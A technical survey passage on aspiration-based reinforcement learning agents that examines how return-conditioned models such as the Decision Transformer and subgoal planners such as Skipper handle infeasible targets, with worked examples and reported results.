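The planner of Dima and colleagues doesn't collect these boundaries. It searches for policies whose returns lie in a certain direction from the target, measured by angle, and such a policy needn't maximize any weighted sum of the metrics. An earlier sketch of the method, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, did use policies that maximize weighted sums. Using them again would give the planner an outer boundary for each corner without extra computation. The agent would only need to know these policies' returns and wouldn't have to follow any of them.

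Before declaring a target infeasible, such a planner could check that at least one boundary excludes it. If none does and the target lies outside the inner approximation, the planner could maximize again in the direction from the nearest known reachable point to the target. Each attempt would either bring the inner approximation closer to the target or add a boundary that may exclude it. If time ran out first, the planner could aim for the nearest known reachable point and report that the original target was undecided.

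The maximizations don't have to be exact. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) proves that both approximations remain valid if the planner uses the actual return of the policy it found as the corner and a proven upper limit as the boundary. Suppose the shopper's best known policy brings 7.5 pieces of fruit in total. The planner may refuse a target of 8 if it can prove that no policy brings more than 7.9, but it has to keep looking if it can only prove a limit of 8.2.

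Learned values come without such proofs, so the boundary needs an error margin. Miryoosefi and colleagues allow for two errors. The learned policy may fall short of the best one, and the estimate of its return may be off. Their algorithm reports that a target is infeasible only if the estimated return misses it by more than the sum of these errors. For example, suppose the shopper's learned policy seems to bring 7.7 pieces of fruit, the best policy may bring 0.3 more, and the estimate may be 0.2 too low. The true maximum could then be 8.2, so the agent shouldn't refuse a target of 8.

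This rule is only as reliable as the two error limits, which a designer rarely knows for a neural network. Miryoosefi and colleagues also stop when training runs too long without success, and call the problem "empirically infeasible". They distinguish this from actual infeasibility, and an agent's fallback rule should do the same. Early in training, Dumas's agents would have failed such a test even for targets that were easy to reach.

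## Sequence models asked for returns they cannot deliver

A planner with a model of the world can calculate which returns are feasible before it accepts a target. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, accepts any target its user enters. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, and it learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. For each step of an episode, it receives the state and the return collected from that point on, and learns to predict the recorded agent's action.

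To use the trained model, the user enters a desired return in place of the recorded one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the model then predicts an action, receives the reward and the next state, updates the desired return by the subtraction rule, and predicts again. The transformer itself seems to matter little, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that a small ordinary network, prompted the same way, matches the Decision Transformer on most standard robot-locomotion tasks. Both are return-conditioned agents.

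A return-conditioned agent has no estimate of the highest and lowest feasible return, and its recorded episodes take the place of the feasible set. These records can contain returns that no policy achieves on average, because some episodes went well by luck. They can also leave out returns that some policy could achieve, if no episode combined the best parts of several others.

### A guaranteed return that the model gambles for

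*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the effect of lucky episodes using a task with one step and three actions. The first action always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time and otherwise loses 6, so it averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble and averages −5. An agent that acted at random collected the data, so each action makes up a third of the records.

Someone now asks the model for a return of 1. It has learned how often each action preceded that return:

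P(action | return of 1) ∝ P(action) · P(return of 1 | action)

For the safe action the right-hand side is 1/3 · 1, and for the second action it is 1/3 · 1/2. The model therefore plays safe two thirds of the time and gambles one third of the time, and its average return is

2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−2.5) = −0.17

The agent could have met the target with certainty. It fails because the episodes that returned 1 include every win of the gamble and none of its losses. More data of the same kind would not change the share of gambles among those episodes, but different data could raise it and make the result worse. If the recorded agent had gambled on the second action 90 percent of the time and played safe otherwise, the model would gamble 82 percent of the time and average −1.86.

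Paster and colleagues also trained real models on this task and on two games. In Connect Four, the agent moves first against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it has a 20 percent chance of neglecting the rightmost column. The agent can guarantee a win by playing perfectly, or it can stack four pieces on the right and hope the opponent doesn't block them. Half the recorded games come from a nearly perfect player and half from one that only stacks on the right. The second game is a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it builds a tile worth 128.

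The table gives each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1 in every task. Conservative Q-learning is a value-based method that deliberately keeps its estimates low. The last column gives results for the repair that Paster and colleagues propose.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Conditioning on average returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
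| Connect Four | 0.8 (at most 0.2 according to the text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The two Connect Four figures contradict each other. The lower one is more plausible, because it corresponds to winning about 60 percent of games, and a simpler return-conditioned network reached 0.24 in the same setting. In 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000.

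### Conditioning on average returns

ESPER fixes this by replacing each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. A network first sorts the episodes into clusters. Its training rewards cluster labels that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes labels that help predict what the environment does next. A good cluster therefore groups episodes in which the agent acted similarly, whether or not it was lucky. A second network estimates the average return of each cluster, and the return-conditioned model trains on these averages.

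In the gambling task, each cluster ideally contains all episodes with the same action. Winning episodes of the second action now have the label −2.5. Only the safe action has the label 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 chooses it.

The new labels, which are average returns, also provide something like the missing feasible set. In the game 2048, an episode returns either 0 or 1, so the user can't tell from individual returns which win rates are possible. The averages are spread between 0 and 1, and with them the user could set the agent to win anywhere from 30 to 80 percent of its games.

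Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning on a goal reliably achieves it if and only if knowing that the agent will reach the goal doesn't change the probabilities of the next states. Yang and colleagues found an error in the first proof while working on the same problem. The corrected guarantee requires a policy that remembers the whole episode so far, although policies without memory worked well in the experiments. Their method also depends on a good model of the environment's transitions, and its results vary with the clustering.

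*Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a network to take a desired expected return and produce the weights of an entire policy. A second network predicts the expected return of any policy, and training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the desired return. Each policy's record is a single episode, so luck affects the data here too. But a network that minimizes squared error learns averages, and lucky episodes count no more than unlucky ones.

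The original weakness is still a standard caveat. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, from 2026, warns that conditioning on a high return selects actions with good best cases instead of good averages when chance plays a large role. Most later work tests agents on simulated robots with little or no randomness, where the problem hardly shows.

### Two meanings of falling short

The Decision Transformer's target is a realized return, the total reward from one episode, whereas the aspirations in the earlier cases were expected returns. This difference determines what an agent does when it is behind its target.

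In the 1960s, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who needs a fixed sum and faces unfavorable odds. Suppose the gambler has 10 and needs 20, and every even-money bet succeeds with a probability of 45 percent. If all bets have the same size and the gambler is n bets away from both ruin and the goal, the chance of success is

1 / ( 1 + (0.55/0.45)ⁿ )

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching 20 | Average final wealth |
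|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 9.0 |
| 5 | 40% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 27% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 12% | 2.4 |
| No bets | 0% | 10.0 |

When the odds are unfavorable, a gambler who must have 20 should bet everything at once. Dubins and Savage proved that no other strategy has a better chance of reaching the target, and they called it bold play. Small bets take more rounds, so the unfavorable odds have more effect.

Suppose an agent is told instead to achieve an expected wealth of 20. Every bet loses a tenth of its stake on average, so no policy has an expected wealth above 10. If the agent knows this and falls back on the policy with the highest mean, it doesn't bet at all. This is the most cautious policy, whereas the same shortfall of 10 leads to the boldest policy under the other target.

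A target for the realized return doesn't always favor risk. If each bet succeeded 55 percent of the time, the gambler would have an 88 percent chance of reaching 20 by betting one unit at a time, compared with 55 percent for one large bet. The gambler takes risks only when ordinary play would on average fall short of the target.

An expected-return target also does not rule out risky policies. An agent with an aspiration of 9 can stake all its money on one bet, or place ten bets of one unit and stop. Both policies average exactly 9, but the first ends at 0 or 20, while the second typically ends within about 3 of its average. The agent needs a further criterion to prefer the second.

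After a shortfall, an agent that aims at a realized return has reason to gamble if no steady course can still reach its target. An agent that aims at an expected return instead moves towards the actions with the highest mean, so it gambles only if a gamble has that mean or the agent wrongly believes it does. Learned value estimates can lead to this mistake because overestimation grows with the spread of the rewards, which makes a gamble more likely than a steady action to look better than it is.

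The Decision Transformer imitates actions in proportion to how often they preceded the requested return, so it follows neither criterion exactly. Suppose half its training records come from a gambler who bets everything and half from one who bets single units. Among the episodes that ended at 20, 79 percent began with the large bet. A model asked for 20 would therefore favour risk, making the large bet 79 percent of the time, but it would reach its target in only 38 percent of episodes, compared with 45 percent for bold play.

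### Asking for more than the records contain

Users often ask for returns higher than any in the data because they hope for better behavior than the recorded agents showed. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested such requests on simulated walking robots. The small ordinary network followed the request up to about the best recorded return. Beyond that point, its performance collapsed on the dataset with mostly poor episodes, while the Decision Transformer's performance stayed near its best.

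Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was ignoring the requested return. It receives the state and the requested return as separate inputs, and its attention mechanism can give an input almost no weight. They merged the two inputs into one so that the transformer could no longer ignore the requested return. The modified transformer's performance also fell when the requested return was outside the recorded range.

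Neither network compensates for an impossible target as the apple harvesters did. Neither has an estimate of the maximum achievable return to compare with the target, so its output depends on how it extrapolates from its training. In one dataset for a running robot, requesting the expert's return gave a score of −0.4, where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert performance.

Nguyen and colleagues give episodes with high returns more weight in training. They also take the best 5 percent of episodes, raise their recorded returns to at least the highest in the data, and train the network to choose the same actions. The network thus learns to imitate good recorded behavior when the requested return is too high. In the running example, this raised the score from −0.4 to 40.4. Over nine datasets, the small network's average score rose from 64.6 to 76.5.

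This training amounts to a fallback rule like that of Dumas's agents, except that it stays closer to actions that someone has already tried.

A simpler option is to clip the request, replacing any target above the recorded range with a fixed value near its upper end. This needs no retraining and keeps targets within the range the network has seen. Nguyen and colleagues object that the right value differs between datasets. For one walking robot, the small network did best at 80 percent of the highest recorded return on one dataset and at 100 percent on two others. A user would have to find the value by trial, which learning from records should avoid. Clipping also rules out improvement beyond the data. In two Atari games, their retrained network scored far above the best recorded return when given a target of five times that return.

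The second objection matters less for an agent with an aspiration, because its user wants a particular return. If that return is higher than any on record, the agent should warn the user before it tries to extrapolate. But clipping requests at the highest recorded return is still a problem, because that return may have been lucky and reaching it again would take the same luck. A better limit would be the highest average return among groups of similar episodes.

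The other weakness is that the request changes during the episode. Suppose the recorded harvesters picked between 2 and 4 kilograms a day for ten days, and the user asks for 36 kilograms. A check at the start would pass this request because it is within the recorded range of 20 to 40. But if the model picks only 3 kilograms a day for the first five days, it has to pick 21 in the remaining five, or 4.2 a day, which is more than any recorded harvester managed. The agent therefore has to clip the request again at every step, using the returns recorded from similar states with the same amount of time left.

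*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) builds such a limit into a model that decides which notifications to send. The network also predicts the distribution of future returns, and operators request a quantile of that distribution instead of a specific return. A request for the 80th percentile therefore stays close to what the network predicts is possible. In a highly random task, though, a high percentile of realized returns partly reflects good luck, so using quantiles solves the problem of range but not the problem in the gambling task.

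During training, it can help to ask for a little more than the best return so far. Faccio and colleagues found that asking for 20 more worked slightly better than asking for the best return itself. The agent tried each new policy, and that policy's actual return was added to the data, a form of correction that is no longer available once training ends.

### Returns that no recorded episode shows

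The highest recorded return can also be too low a limit. Suppose every episode passes through the same halfway point. In one recorded episode, the agent collected 3 apples before that point and none after. In another, it collected none before and 3 after. A policy that copied the first half of the first episode and the second half of the second would collect 6. But both episodes are labeled 3 at the start, so the data contain no example for a model asked for 6 to follow.

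Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, prove that this can happen even if chance plays no role and the data contain every action in every state. For any return-conditioned method that uses only the current state and the remaining return, they construct a task where the agent misses the best feasible return by at least 1/2, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The labels give only the total reward still to come, so two tasks with different rewards can produce the same labels, and the method can't distinguish them.

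Their remedy is to learn a model of the environment and use it to simulate new episodes that combine recorded behavior in new ways. The return-conditioned agent then learns from the recorded and simulated episodes together. This would fill in the missing 6 apples, but it also makes the range depend on the learned model, whose errors could add returns that don't exist.

### Several targets at once

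With several metrics, a request can be infeasible even if each part is feasible on its own. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) train one network on vectors of returns. The user enters a desired return for every metric and a desired number of steps, and the agent reduces each metric's target by the reward it receives on that metric.

In one test task, a cart collects two kinds of ore and can carry 1.5 units in total. It can bring home 1 unit of either kind, but a request for 1 unit of each exceeds its capacity, and nothing in the network determines which amount to reduce. The agent might fill the cart with one ore or the other, or do something unrelated to the request.

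During training, the agent sets each request by taking one of the best recorded returns and raising a single metric by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of the best returns found so far. Reymond and colleagues intend this to keep the request within reach. The request can still be unreachable, because a full cart with 1 unit of one ore and 0.5 of the other has no room for more of either. An unreachable request does no lasting harm during training, since the agent stores the new episode with the return it actually achieved.

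After training, the user can choose from the return vectors that the agent has found. This helps prevent requests for unreachable returns, because every vector on the list has occurred at least once. In a task with chance events, however, a vector might have occurred through luck, and the method does not account for this. The list also contains only the best compromises, which is not enough for an agent asked for a moderate amount of both ores.

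In safety research, the two-target problem commonly involves one target for reward and one for cost, such as the number of collisions or moments of excessive speed. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the Constrained Decision Transformer, which receives both targets and subtracts accumulated reward and cost from them. Users typically set the reward target to the highest reward in the data and the cost target to the permitted limit.

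This practice can produce targets that conflict. Suppose the best recorded episode earned a reward of 100 at a cost of 30, a more careful one earned 60 at a cost of 15, and the cost limit is 20. The agent is then asked for a reward of 100 at a cost of 20, which no recorded episode achieved and perhaps no policy can. If the agent exceeds the limit during the episode, its remaining cost target becomes negative, and no recorded episode had a negative cost.

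Wachi and colleagues measured how an agent's actual cost changed with its cost target. In some tasks the agent exceeded the target, in others it stayed needlessly far below it, and in some it did both, depending on the target. In their main comparison, it broke the limit in two of nine tasks, reaching 2.2 times the permitted cost in one. In a hopping task, it used only 12 percent of the permitted cost and earned less than it could have.

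### Measuring the gap between request and result

Wachi and colleagues measure this gap and choose better targets instead of retraining the model to remove it. Their method treats average reward and average cost as unknown functions of the two targets and estimates each with a Gaussian process. This statistical method fits a smooth curve or surface to a few noisy measurements and estimates how uncertain the fit is between them.

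The procedure begins with a cautious pair of targets that the designer knows to be safe. It then tries other pairs only if even a pessimistic estimate of their cost stays below the limit. Each trial reduces uncertainty about the surface and can bring new pairs into the safe region. Once this region stops growing usefully, the method searches it for the pair with the highest reward.

Their theory explains why a smooth surface is a reasonable guess. For episodes of H steps and n recorded episodes, the result differs from the request by a smooth random function multiplied by

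H² / √n

plus a small systematic error and a remainder that vanishes faster as the data grow. An episode twice as long therefore needs 16 times as many recordings to keep the main term the same size. The derivation assumes that transitions are nearly deterministic and that returns like the requested one occur in the data. It doesn't cover strongly random tasks or requests far outside the records.

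This was the only one of seven methods that stayed within the cost limit in all nine tasks. In the task where the Constrained Decision Transformer had exceeded the limit, better targets for the same kind of model reduced the cost from 2.2 to 0.77 times the limit, while the reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41. In the hopping task, the cost rose from 0.12 to 0.42 times the limit and the reward from 0.68 to 0.83. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and Wachi and colleagues expect that a few unsafe trials may occur in practice.

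The method searches for the highest safe reward, but its measurements would also suit an agent with an aspiration. Suppose a model averages 50 when asked for 60, and 62 when asked for 80. A user who wants 60 would need to ask for about 77. If the measured average never rises above 65 for any request, an aspiration of 70 is out of reach for this model. The measurements would thus give the user an estimate of the feasible range based on average results, which the records alone don't provide. But the estimate covers only behavior that requests to this model can produce. In the gambling task, the best request still led to an average of about 0, although a return of 1 was available.

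### Checking each action against a learned value

Measuring whole episodes requires trials in the real environment. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks individual actions with a value function learned from the records. At each step, the paper's system, Doctor, generates several requests close to the target, and a transformer proposes an action for each. Doctor takes the action whose learned value is closest to the target, then subtracts the resulting reward from the target.

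The error of a single choice has a simple bound. If the best proposal is worth ρ more or less than the target, and no learned value is off by more than ε, the chosen action's true value differs from the target by at most

ρ + 2ε

If the proposals are spread around the target, then on average ρ shrinks in proportion to the number of proposals. The second term remains no matter how many proposals the system generates.

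The check made a clear difference in three robot tasks. The table shows the average absolute difference between requested and achieved returns, on the usual score scale.

| Task | Without the value check | With the value check |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 26.2 | 16.2 |
| Hopping | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Walking | 28.6 | 12.0 |

Low targets may be harder to hit than high ones. In a maze example from Pei and colleagues, requests for returns of 10, 40 and 80 produced 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. The first result is almost four times the request, although these are single runs meant as an illustration.

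Their most relevant test for aspirations uses a simulated clinic, where treatments can help patients or cause adverse events. The data come from a cautious simulated doctor. With a target of 40 percent of the highest recorded return, the system raised returns by 22 percent over plain imitation and reduced adverse events by 52 percent. With a target of 80 percent, returns rose by 65 percent and adverse events fell by 40 percent. The lower target was therefore safer, as advocates of bounded targets would hope. The Decision Transformer barely changed its treatments between the two targets.

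Doctor has a weakness that its error bound doesn't capture. The analysis defines an action's value as the return that follows if the agent then continues in the best way it can. If that value equals the target, the agent can reach the target only by continuing that way. In the shopping trip from the beginning, a shopper with a target of 4 apples who follows Doctor's rule takes public transport, because that option can bring at most 4 apples on average. If the shopper arrives, it can buy one pack of 3 or two packs with 6 in total, and it buys the single pack because 3 is closer to 4. It reaches the market two times out of three, so it averages 2 apples, even though all the values in this calculation are correct and the first choice had an error of zero.

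An aspiration-based agent, which looks at both ends of each action's interval, could have walked and easily averaged 4. Because of how Pei and colleagues train Doctor's value function, its estimates in practice lie somewhere between the average and the best continuation, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. They state that their bound applies to single decisions, and they expect closer results over whole episodes only as a trend.

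Pei and colleagues also prove that when the target exceeds the value of every proposal, the agent takes the best action it can find, because the highest value is then the closest to the target. They welcome this because it makes the system competitive on benchmarks that reward maximizing. If a user sets the target too high by mistake, the result is the same as under the fallback rule of Dumas's agents.

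### Better tracking and more reliable maximizing

In 2026, the most accurate of these models learned to maximize when asked for a return it could not reach. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, train a model so that a higher request never leads to an action with a lower learned value. During training, they change the request by a random amount and penalize the model if the higher request produces the lower-valued action. The penalty depends on the order of the values because value functions learned from fixed records are often wrong in scale.

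The tests covered requests from the lowest to the highest return on the benchmark's scale, with 30 episodes for each. The error measure was the root mean square difference between requested and achieved returns over nine datasets.

| Method | Mean tracking error |
|---|---|
| Yang and Zhang's model | 9.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 |
| Two earlier models that push towards high-value actions | 32.8 and 34.2 |

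The last row shows that a learned value function doesn't by itself help an agent hit a target. The two earlier models use one to raise returns regardless of the request, and they follow requests less closely than the plain Decision Transformer. The new model's accuracy also varies, with an error of 1.2 on the running dataset with many expert episodes and 17.8 on the one with mostly poor episodes.

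The model also transferred to a related task it had not trained for, running at given speeds. Yang and Zhang controlled it only through the requested return. It scored −142, where 0 would be perfect, compared with −765 for the Decision Transformer. A moderate request thus produced a moderate speed, as an aspiration should.

Yang and Zhang prove that the model responds to very large requests by choosing the action with the highest learned value, provided the data cover all actions. They count this as robustness, since older models respond to such requests erratically or ignore them. It also has a drawback for someone who wants to prevent maximizing. Under the subtraction rule, a shortfall raises the request relative to what the model can still get. The old Decision Transformer often failed to respond to this increase, but a model that responds correctly can finish the episode maximizing, like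 the harvester that overestimated its daily yield.

The order constraint doesn't specify where the feasible range ends, so it can't be used to detect when a requested return is out of reach. A designer could cap the remaining request at each step, setting the cap a margin below the average return of similar recorded episodes. The agent would then lower a target that has become unreachable and finish below the original one.

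## Planners that set themselves impossible subgoals

The agents discussed so far received their targets from a user, but some planning agents set their own. They divide a long task into intermediate states, or subgoals, and commit to reaching one at a time. This helps because learned models of the world become unreliable when predicting many steps ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested one such model on robot tasks that take 16 to 53 control steps. The model ranked actions reliably only five to ten steps ahead, and planning purely from its predictions rarely completed a task. Nearby subgoals helped most, but these were states an expert had already reached in the same task, whereas a subgoal that the agent invents may be impossible.

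*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Zhao, 2025), examines impossible subgoals and a learned check that rejects them. An agent that accepts such subgoals has, in effect, an outer approximation of the states it can reach, rather than the returns.

### Why an impossible state can look like a shortcut

Zhao's main test environment is a grid in which the agent has to collect a sword and a shield before it reaches a monster. Stepping into lava or reaching the monster without both items ends the episode. The agent can't put down items it has picked up.

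Skipper, one of the planners in the thesis, uses a neural network called a generator to propose candidate states. Skipper then estimates how hard it is to get from each candidate to every other, finds the best route to the goal through these states, and heads for the first state on the route.

The generator can propose a state that doesn't exist in the environment, such as a grid without the agent in it, or one that no agent can enter, such as a square enclosed by lava. It can also propose a real state that the agent can't reach from its current one. For example, an agent that holds the sword can never return to a state in which it doesn't.

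An impossible subgoal does no harm if the agent recognizes it as unreachable. But the agent's distance estimates come from states it has experienced, so its estimate for an impossible state is a guess. Suppose the agent is 24 steps from the monster, and a real subgoal halfway divides the route into two legs of 12. If the agent wrongly places an impossible state 3 steps from both itself and the monster, the route through that state seems to take 6 steps, so the agent chooses it.

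This can happen even when impossible states are rare. Zhao found that about 3 percent of Skipper's candidates were permanently infeasible and about 5 percent temporarily so. Skipper keeps 24 candidates in this environment. If their errors are independent, 86 percent of these sets include at least one infeasible candidate, and the planner picks whichever candidate looks best. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that a planner that optimizes inside a learned model ends up searching for the model's errors. The search for refugee placement policies had the same flaw.

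LEAP, another planner in the thesis, is more vulnerable because it commits to a chain of subgoals, and one impossible subgoal makes the whole chain impossible. If 8 percent of its candidates were infeasible, 22 percent of random three-subgoal chains would contain at least one. LEAP then refines a population of 512 chains over ten rounds, favoring those that seem shortest in each round.

### A histogram of arrival times

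Zhao argues that better generators can't fully solve the problem, because a generator that can propose new states will inevitably propose some false ones. Zhao therefore leaves the generator unchanged and adds a separate network, the feasibility evaluator, which checks each target before the agent commits to it. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) states that errors can arise when a model encodes an observation, predicts the next state or turns the prediction back into an image, and that later stages amplify earlier errors.

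The evaluator learns how many steps the agent will need to get from a state s to a target g. After each observed step from s to s′, it updates its estimate:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ meets the target, and infinite if the episode ends in s′ without meeting it. Nobody has to label targets as possible or impossible. If a target is reachable, D is 0 at some states, and the estimates settle around the true distances. An unreachable target has no such states, so each update pushes the estimate higher.

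The evaluator stores the distribution D as a histogram with 16 bins. The first 15 bins give the probability of arriving in exactly 1 step, exactly 2 steps, and so on up to 15, and the last bin holds the remaining probability. If the histogram has 50 percent at 4 steps, 20 percent at 5 and 30 percent in the last bin, the probability of arriving within 4 steps is 50 percent, and within 5 steps it is 70 percent. The same network can therefore be used to estimate the probability of arriving by any deadline up to 15 steps.

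The evaluator's distance estimates for impossible targets rise gradually. If it initially places such a target 3 steps from every state, it needs 13 full rounds of updates to move all the probability into the last bin, and many more at a normal learning rate. Dumas's agents, whose values started at zero, took similarly long to recognize high returns as feasible. The evaluator learns faster around lava because every fatal step supplies an infinite distance.

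The histogram has 16 bins, so a state 20 steps away looks the same as an impossible one. D also depends on the agent's current policy, so the evaluator may reject a state that a more skilled agent could reach. Even an evaluator that learned D perfectly would therefore give an inner approximation of the reachable states.

### Why the training data must include unreachable targets

Agents of this kind usually learn by hindsight relabeling. After an episode, the learner treats a state that the agent happened to reach as if it had been the target all along. This makes good use of failed attempts, but if the target always comes from later in the same episode, the learner never sees an unreachable one. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues point out in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, the conference paper behind the thesis chapter, that more training of this kind can't correct the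 resulting errors.

Choosing targets from anywhere in the episode adds some unreachable ones, such as states from before the agent picked up the sword. But training episodes start at random positions and often end early in lava, so they cover little of the grid. Zhao also takes targets from the generator, whose proposals include the impossible states that the agent will later have to judge, and from other episodes in the same grid. If the agent picked up the shield first in one episode and the sword first in another, the learner can pair a sword-only state with a shield-only target and learn that no path connects them.

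An earlier workshop version, *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024), varied the training data for Skipper's own distance estimator. It shows that training mostly on difficult targets is also a mistake.

| Source of training targets | Estimates for reachable targets | Estimates for unreachable targets | Success on new grids |
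|---|---|---|---|
| Same episode | Accurate | Poor | Mediocre |
| All episodes in the same grid | Poor at short distances | Better for temporarily infeasible states | Lowest |
| Generator | Poor | Accurate for permanently infeasible states | Poor |
| Mixtures of these | Accurate | Better, depending on the mixture | Clearly higher |

The estimator trained only on generated targets was good at spotting impossible states, but the agent did badly because the estimator misjudged the ordinary states the agent needed. The thesis mainly uses a mixture in which half the targets come from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator.

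### What rejection did for the planners

Zhao trained each agent on 50 grids for 1.5 million steps and repeated every experiment 20 times. Zhao then tested the Skipper agents on 80 new grids, 20 at each of four lava densities. Two were lower than the density used in training and two were higher. The agents started without either item and as far from the monster as possible.

With the evaluator, Skipper chose both kinds of infeasible state significantly less often and succeeded more often on the new grids. The thesis shows the size of these effects only in graphs. The gain was largest with a mixture that left out generated targets and included more targets from other episodes, which suggests that temporarily infeasible states had caused most of the failures.

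LEAP failed so often on 12 × 12 grids that Zhao moved it to 8 × 8 grids, where the evaluator also improved LEAP's success on new tasks. In a simpler environment without the sword and shield, infeasible states always stay infeasible. Skipper already did well there, and the evaluator improved its results further. The evaluator also helped LEAP more there than it had in the sword-and-shield grids.

The evaluator also helped Dyna, an agent that uses its model to imagine single steps and learns from them as if they had happened. Zhao's version discards an imagined step if the evaluator estimates less than a 5 percent chance of reaching the next state within one step. Its value estimates became more accurate and it performed better on the training grids.

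This is good evidence that the check works in small, fully visible worlds, where researchers can compute which states are reachable. The evidence from richer environments is weaker. Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to Dreamer, an agent that plans in a learned, compressed representation of the world, and saw negligible gains on Atari games after 100,000 steps. They suspect the representation was still changing too much for the evaluator to keep up, but they lacked the computing power for longer runs.

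*MEND* (2026) similarly defines a predicted state in a learned representation as false if it cannot be reached from the current one. The method corrects such predictions instead of rejecting them. An aspiration-based agent does something comparable when it moves an infeasible aspiration to the nearest end of its feasible range.

### From states to expected returns

The apple harvester that put off its work is the closest parallel to the sword and shield, because its target was also reachable at first and became unreachable while it waited. Zhao proves that a target made up of several states is feasible if at least one of them is, just as an aspiration set is feasible if it contains at least one feasible return.

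The analogy fails because an agent can see from the grid whether it has reached a state, but no single episode shows whether it has achieved an expected return. In the shopping trip, a shopper who takes public transport and always buys two packs brings home 6 apples two times out of three. An evaluator that counted a return of 6 as reaching the target would give that target a 67 percent chance, although the highest expected return by public transport is 4. It would also reject a target of 2.5 apples, which the shopper can average but never bring home on a single trip. Choosing targets by their chance of being reached would lead back to the gambler's bold play. Zhao leaves for future work any agents that cannot check whether they have reached their targets.

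Expected returns are also easier to judge than states because an agent can achieve any value between two feasible ones by randomizing. With one metric, a return evaluator therefore only has to find the lowest and highest feasible values. Randomizing between two reachable states doesn't make the states between them reachable, so a state evaluator has to learn about each region separately.

A return evaluator could therefore predict an average instead of an arrival time. Let F(s, ℵ) be the expected return from state s if the agent is given the aspiration ℵ there. After each step, the evaluator would update

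F(s, ℵ) ← r + F(s′, ℵ′)

where ℵ′ is the agent's next aspiration and F is 0 at the end of the episode. A large gap between F(s, ℵ) and ℵ would warn the agent before it commits. Wachi and colleagues measured this gap for whole episodes, but F would estimate it in every state.

The deferring harvester's true limit was four apples a day. F would learn from earlier weeks to predict that it brings in 10 apples when asked for 14, and this warning would come in time, unlike the harvester's own feedback. But the prediction shows only that this agent will miss the target, not that 14 apples are infeasible. To check that, the evaluator also needs the average return of a policy that maximizes from the same state. At the start that average is 28, so the agent should change its plan, but after four idle days it is 12 and the agent has to lower its target.

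That second comparison provides a usable training example of an unreachable return, consisting of a state with three days left, a request for 14 apples, and a record of full-speed picking that averages 12. The learner can easily produce such requests by drawing numbers from beyond the believed range or by pairing a late state with a return from the start of another episode. Evidence that a request is unreachable is harder to get, because a single failure may be due to bad luck or lack of skill. If returns vary with a standard deviation of 3 apples, it takes about 36 episodes to separate an average of 12 from a request for 13 by two standard errors. Producing these episodes also requires a policy that maximizes the return, which is harmless in a simulator but not in a real orchard.

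The evaluator should learn from such results and not from the value estimates that produced the range. Otherwise it will tend to approve the same overestimates.

### What a false rejection costs

Skipper loses little if the evaluator wrongly rejects one of its 24 candidates, because it can usually choose another. If the evaluator rejects too many, Zhao warns, the agent may turn to riskier targets, including infeasible ones. An agent with an aspiration has no other candidates to choose from, so the effect of a rejection depends on its fallback rule.

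Suppose the harvester can actually pick six apples a day and wants 14, but the evaluator accepts at most 10. The table compares a harvester that has a full week left with one that has two days left.

| Time left | Agent accepts 14 | Agent rejects 14 and maximizes | Agent rejects 14 and aims for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days (at most 42 apples) | 14 apples | 42 apples | 10 apples |
| Two days (at most 12 apples) | 12 apples, by maximizing | 12 apples, by maximizing | 10 apples |

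If the agent responds to a rejection by maximizing, as Dumas's agents did, the evaluator can only make things worse, because a correct rejection changes nothing and a false one triples the harvest. If the agent aims for 10 instead, a false rejection reduces the harvest by four apples, while a correct one reduces it by two and avoids maximizing.

A designer can use these losses to set the threshold for rejection. If an episode of maximizing is as bad as losing 40 apples, a correct rejection gains 38 apples and a mistaken one loses 4. The agent should then reject the target whenever the chance that it is infeasible exceeds 4/42, or about 10 percent.

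Repeated checks make false rejections more likely. If each step has a 2 percent chance of a false rejection, an agent has a 33 percent chance of making at least one over 20 steps. If the agent overwrites its aspiration after each rejection, a single error lowers the target for the rest of the episode. The agent should keep the original target, minus what it has already received, so that it can return to that target when a later check finds it feasible.

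False rejections can make an agent too optimistic. Suppose an action usually leads to a return of 10, but 3 percent of the time it leads to −200, so its true average is 3.7. Dyna's 5 percent threshold, which is meant to remove impossible states, could remove the disaster from the imagined steps even though it can really happen. An agent that learned equally from real and imagined steps, minus the rejected ones, would then value the action at 6.8 and overestimate the return it can reach.

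## Safe reinforcement learning with a learned boundary of what can be kept safe

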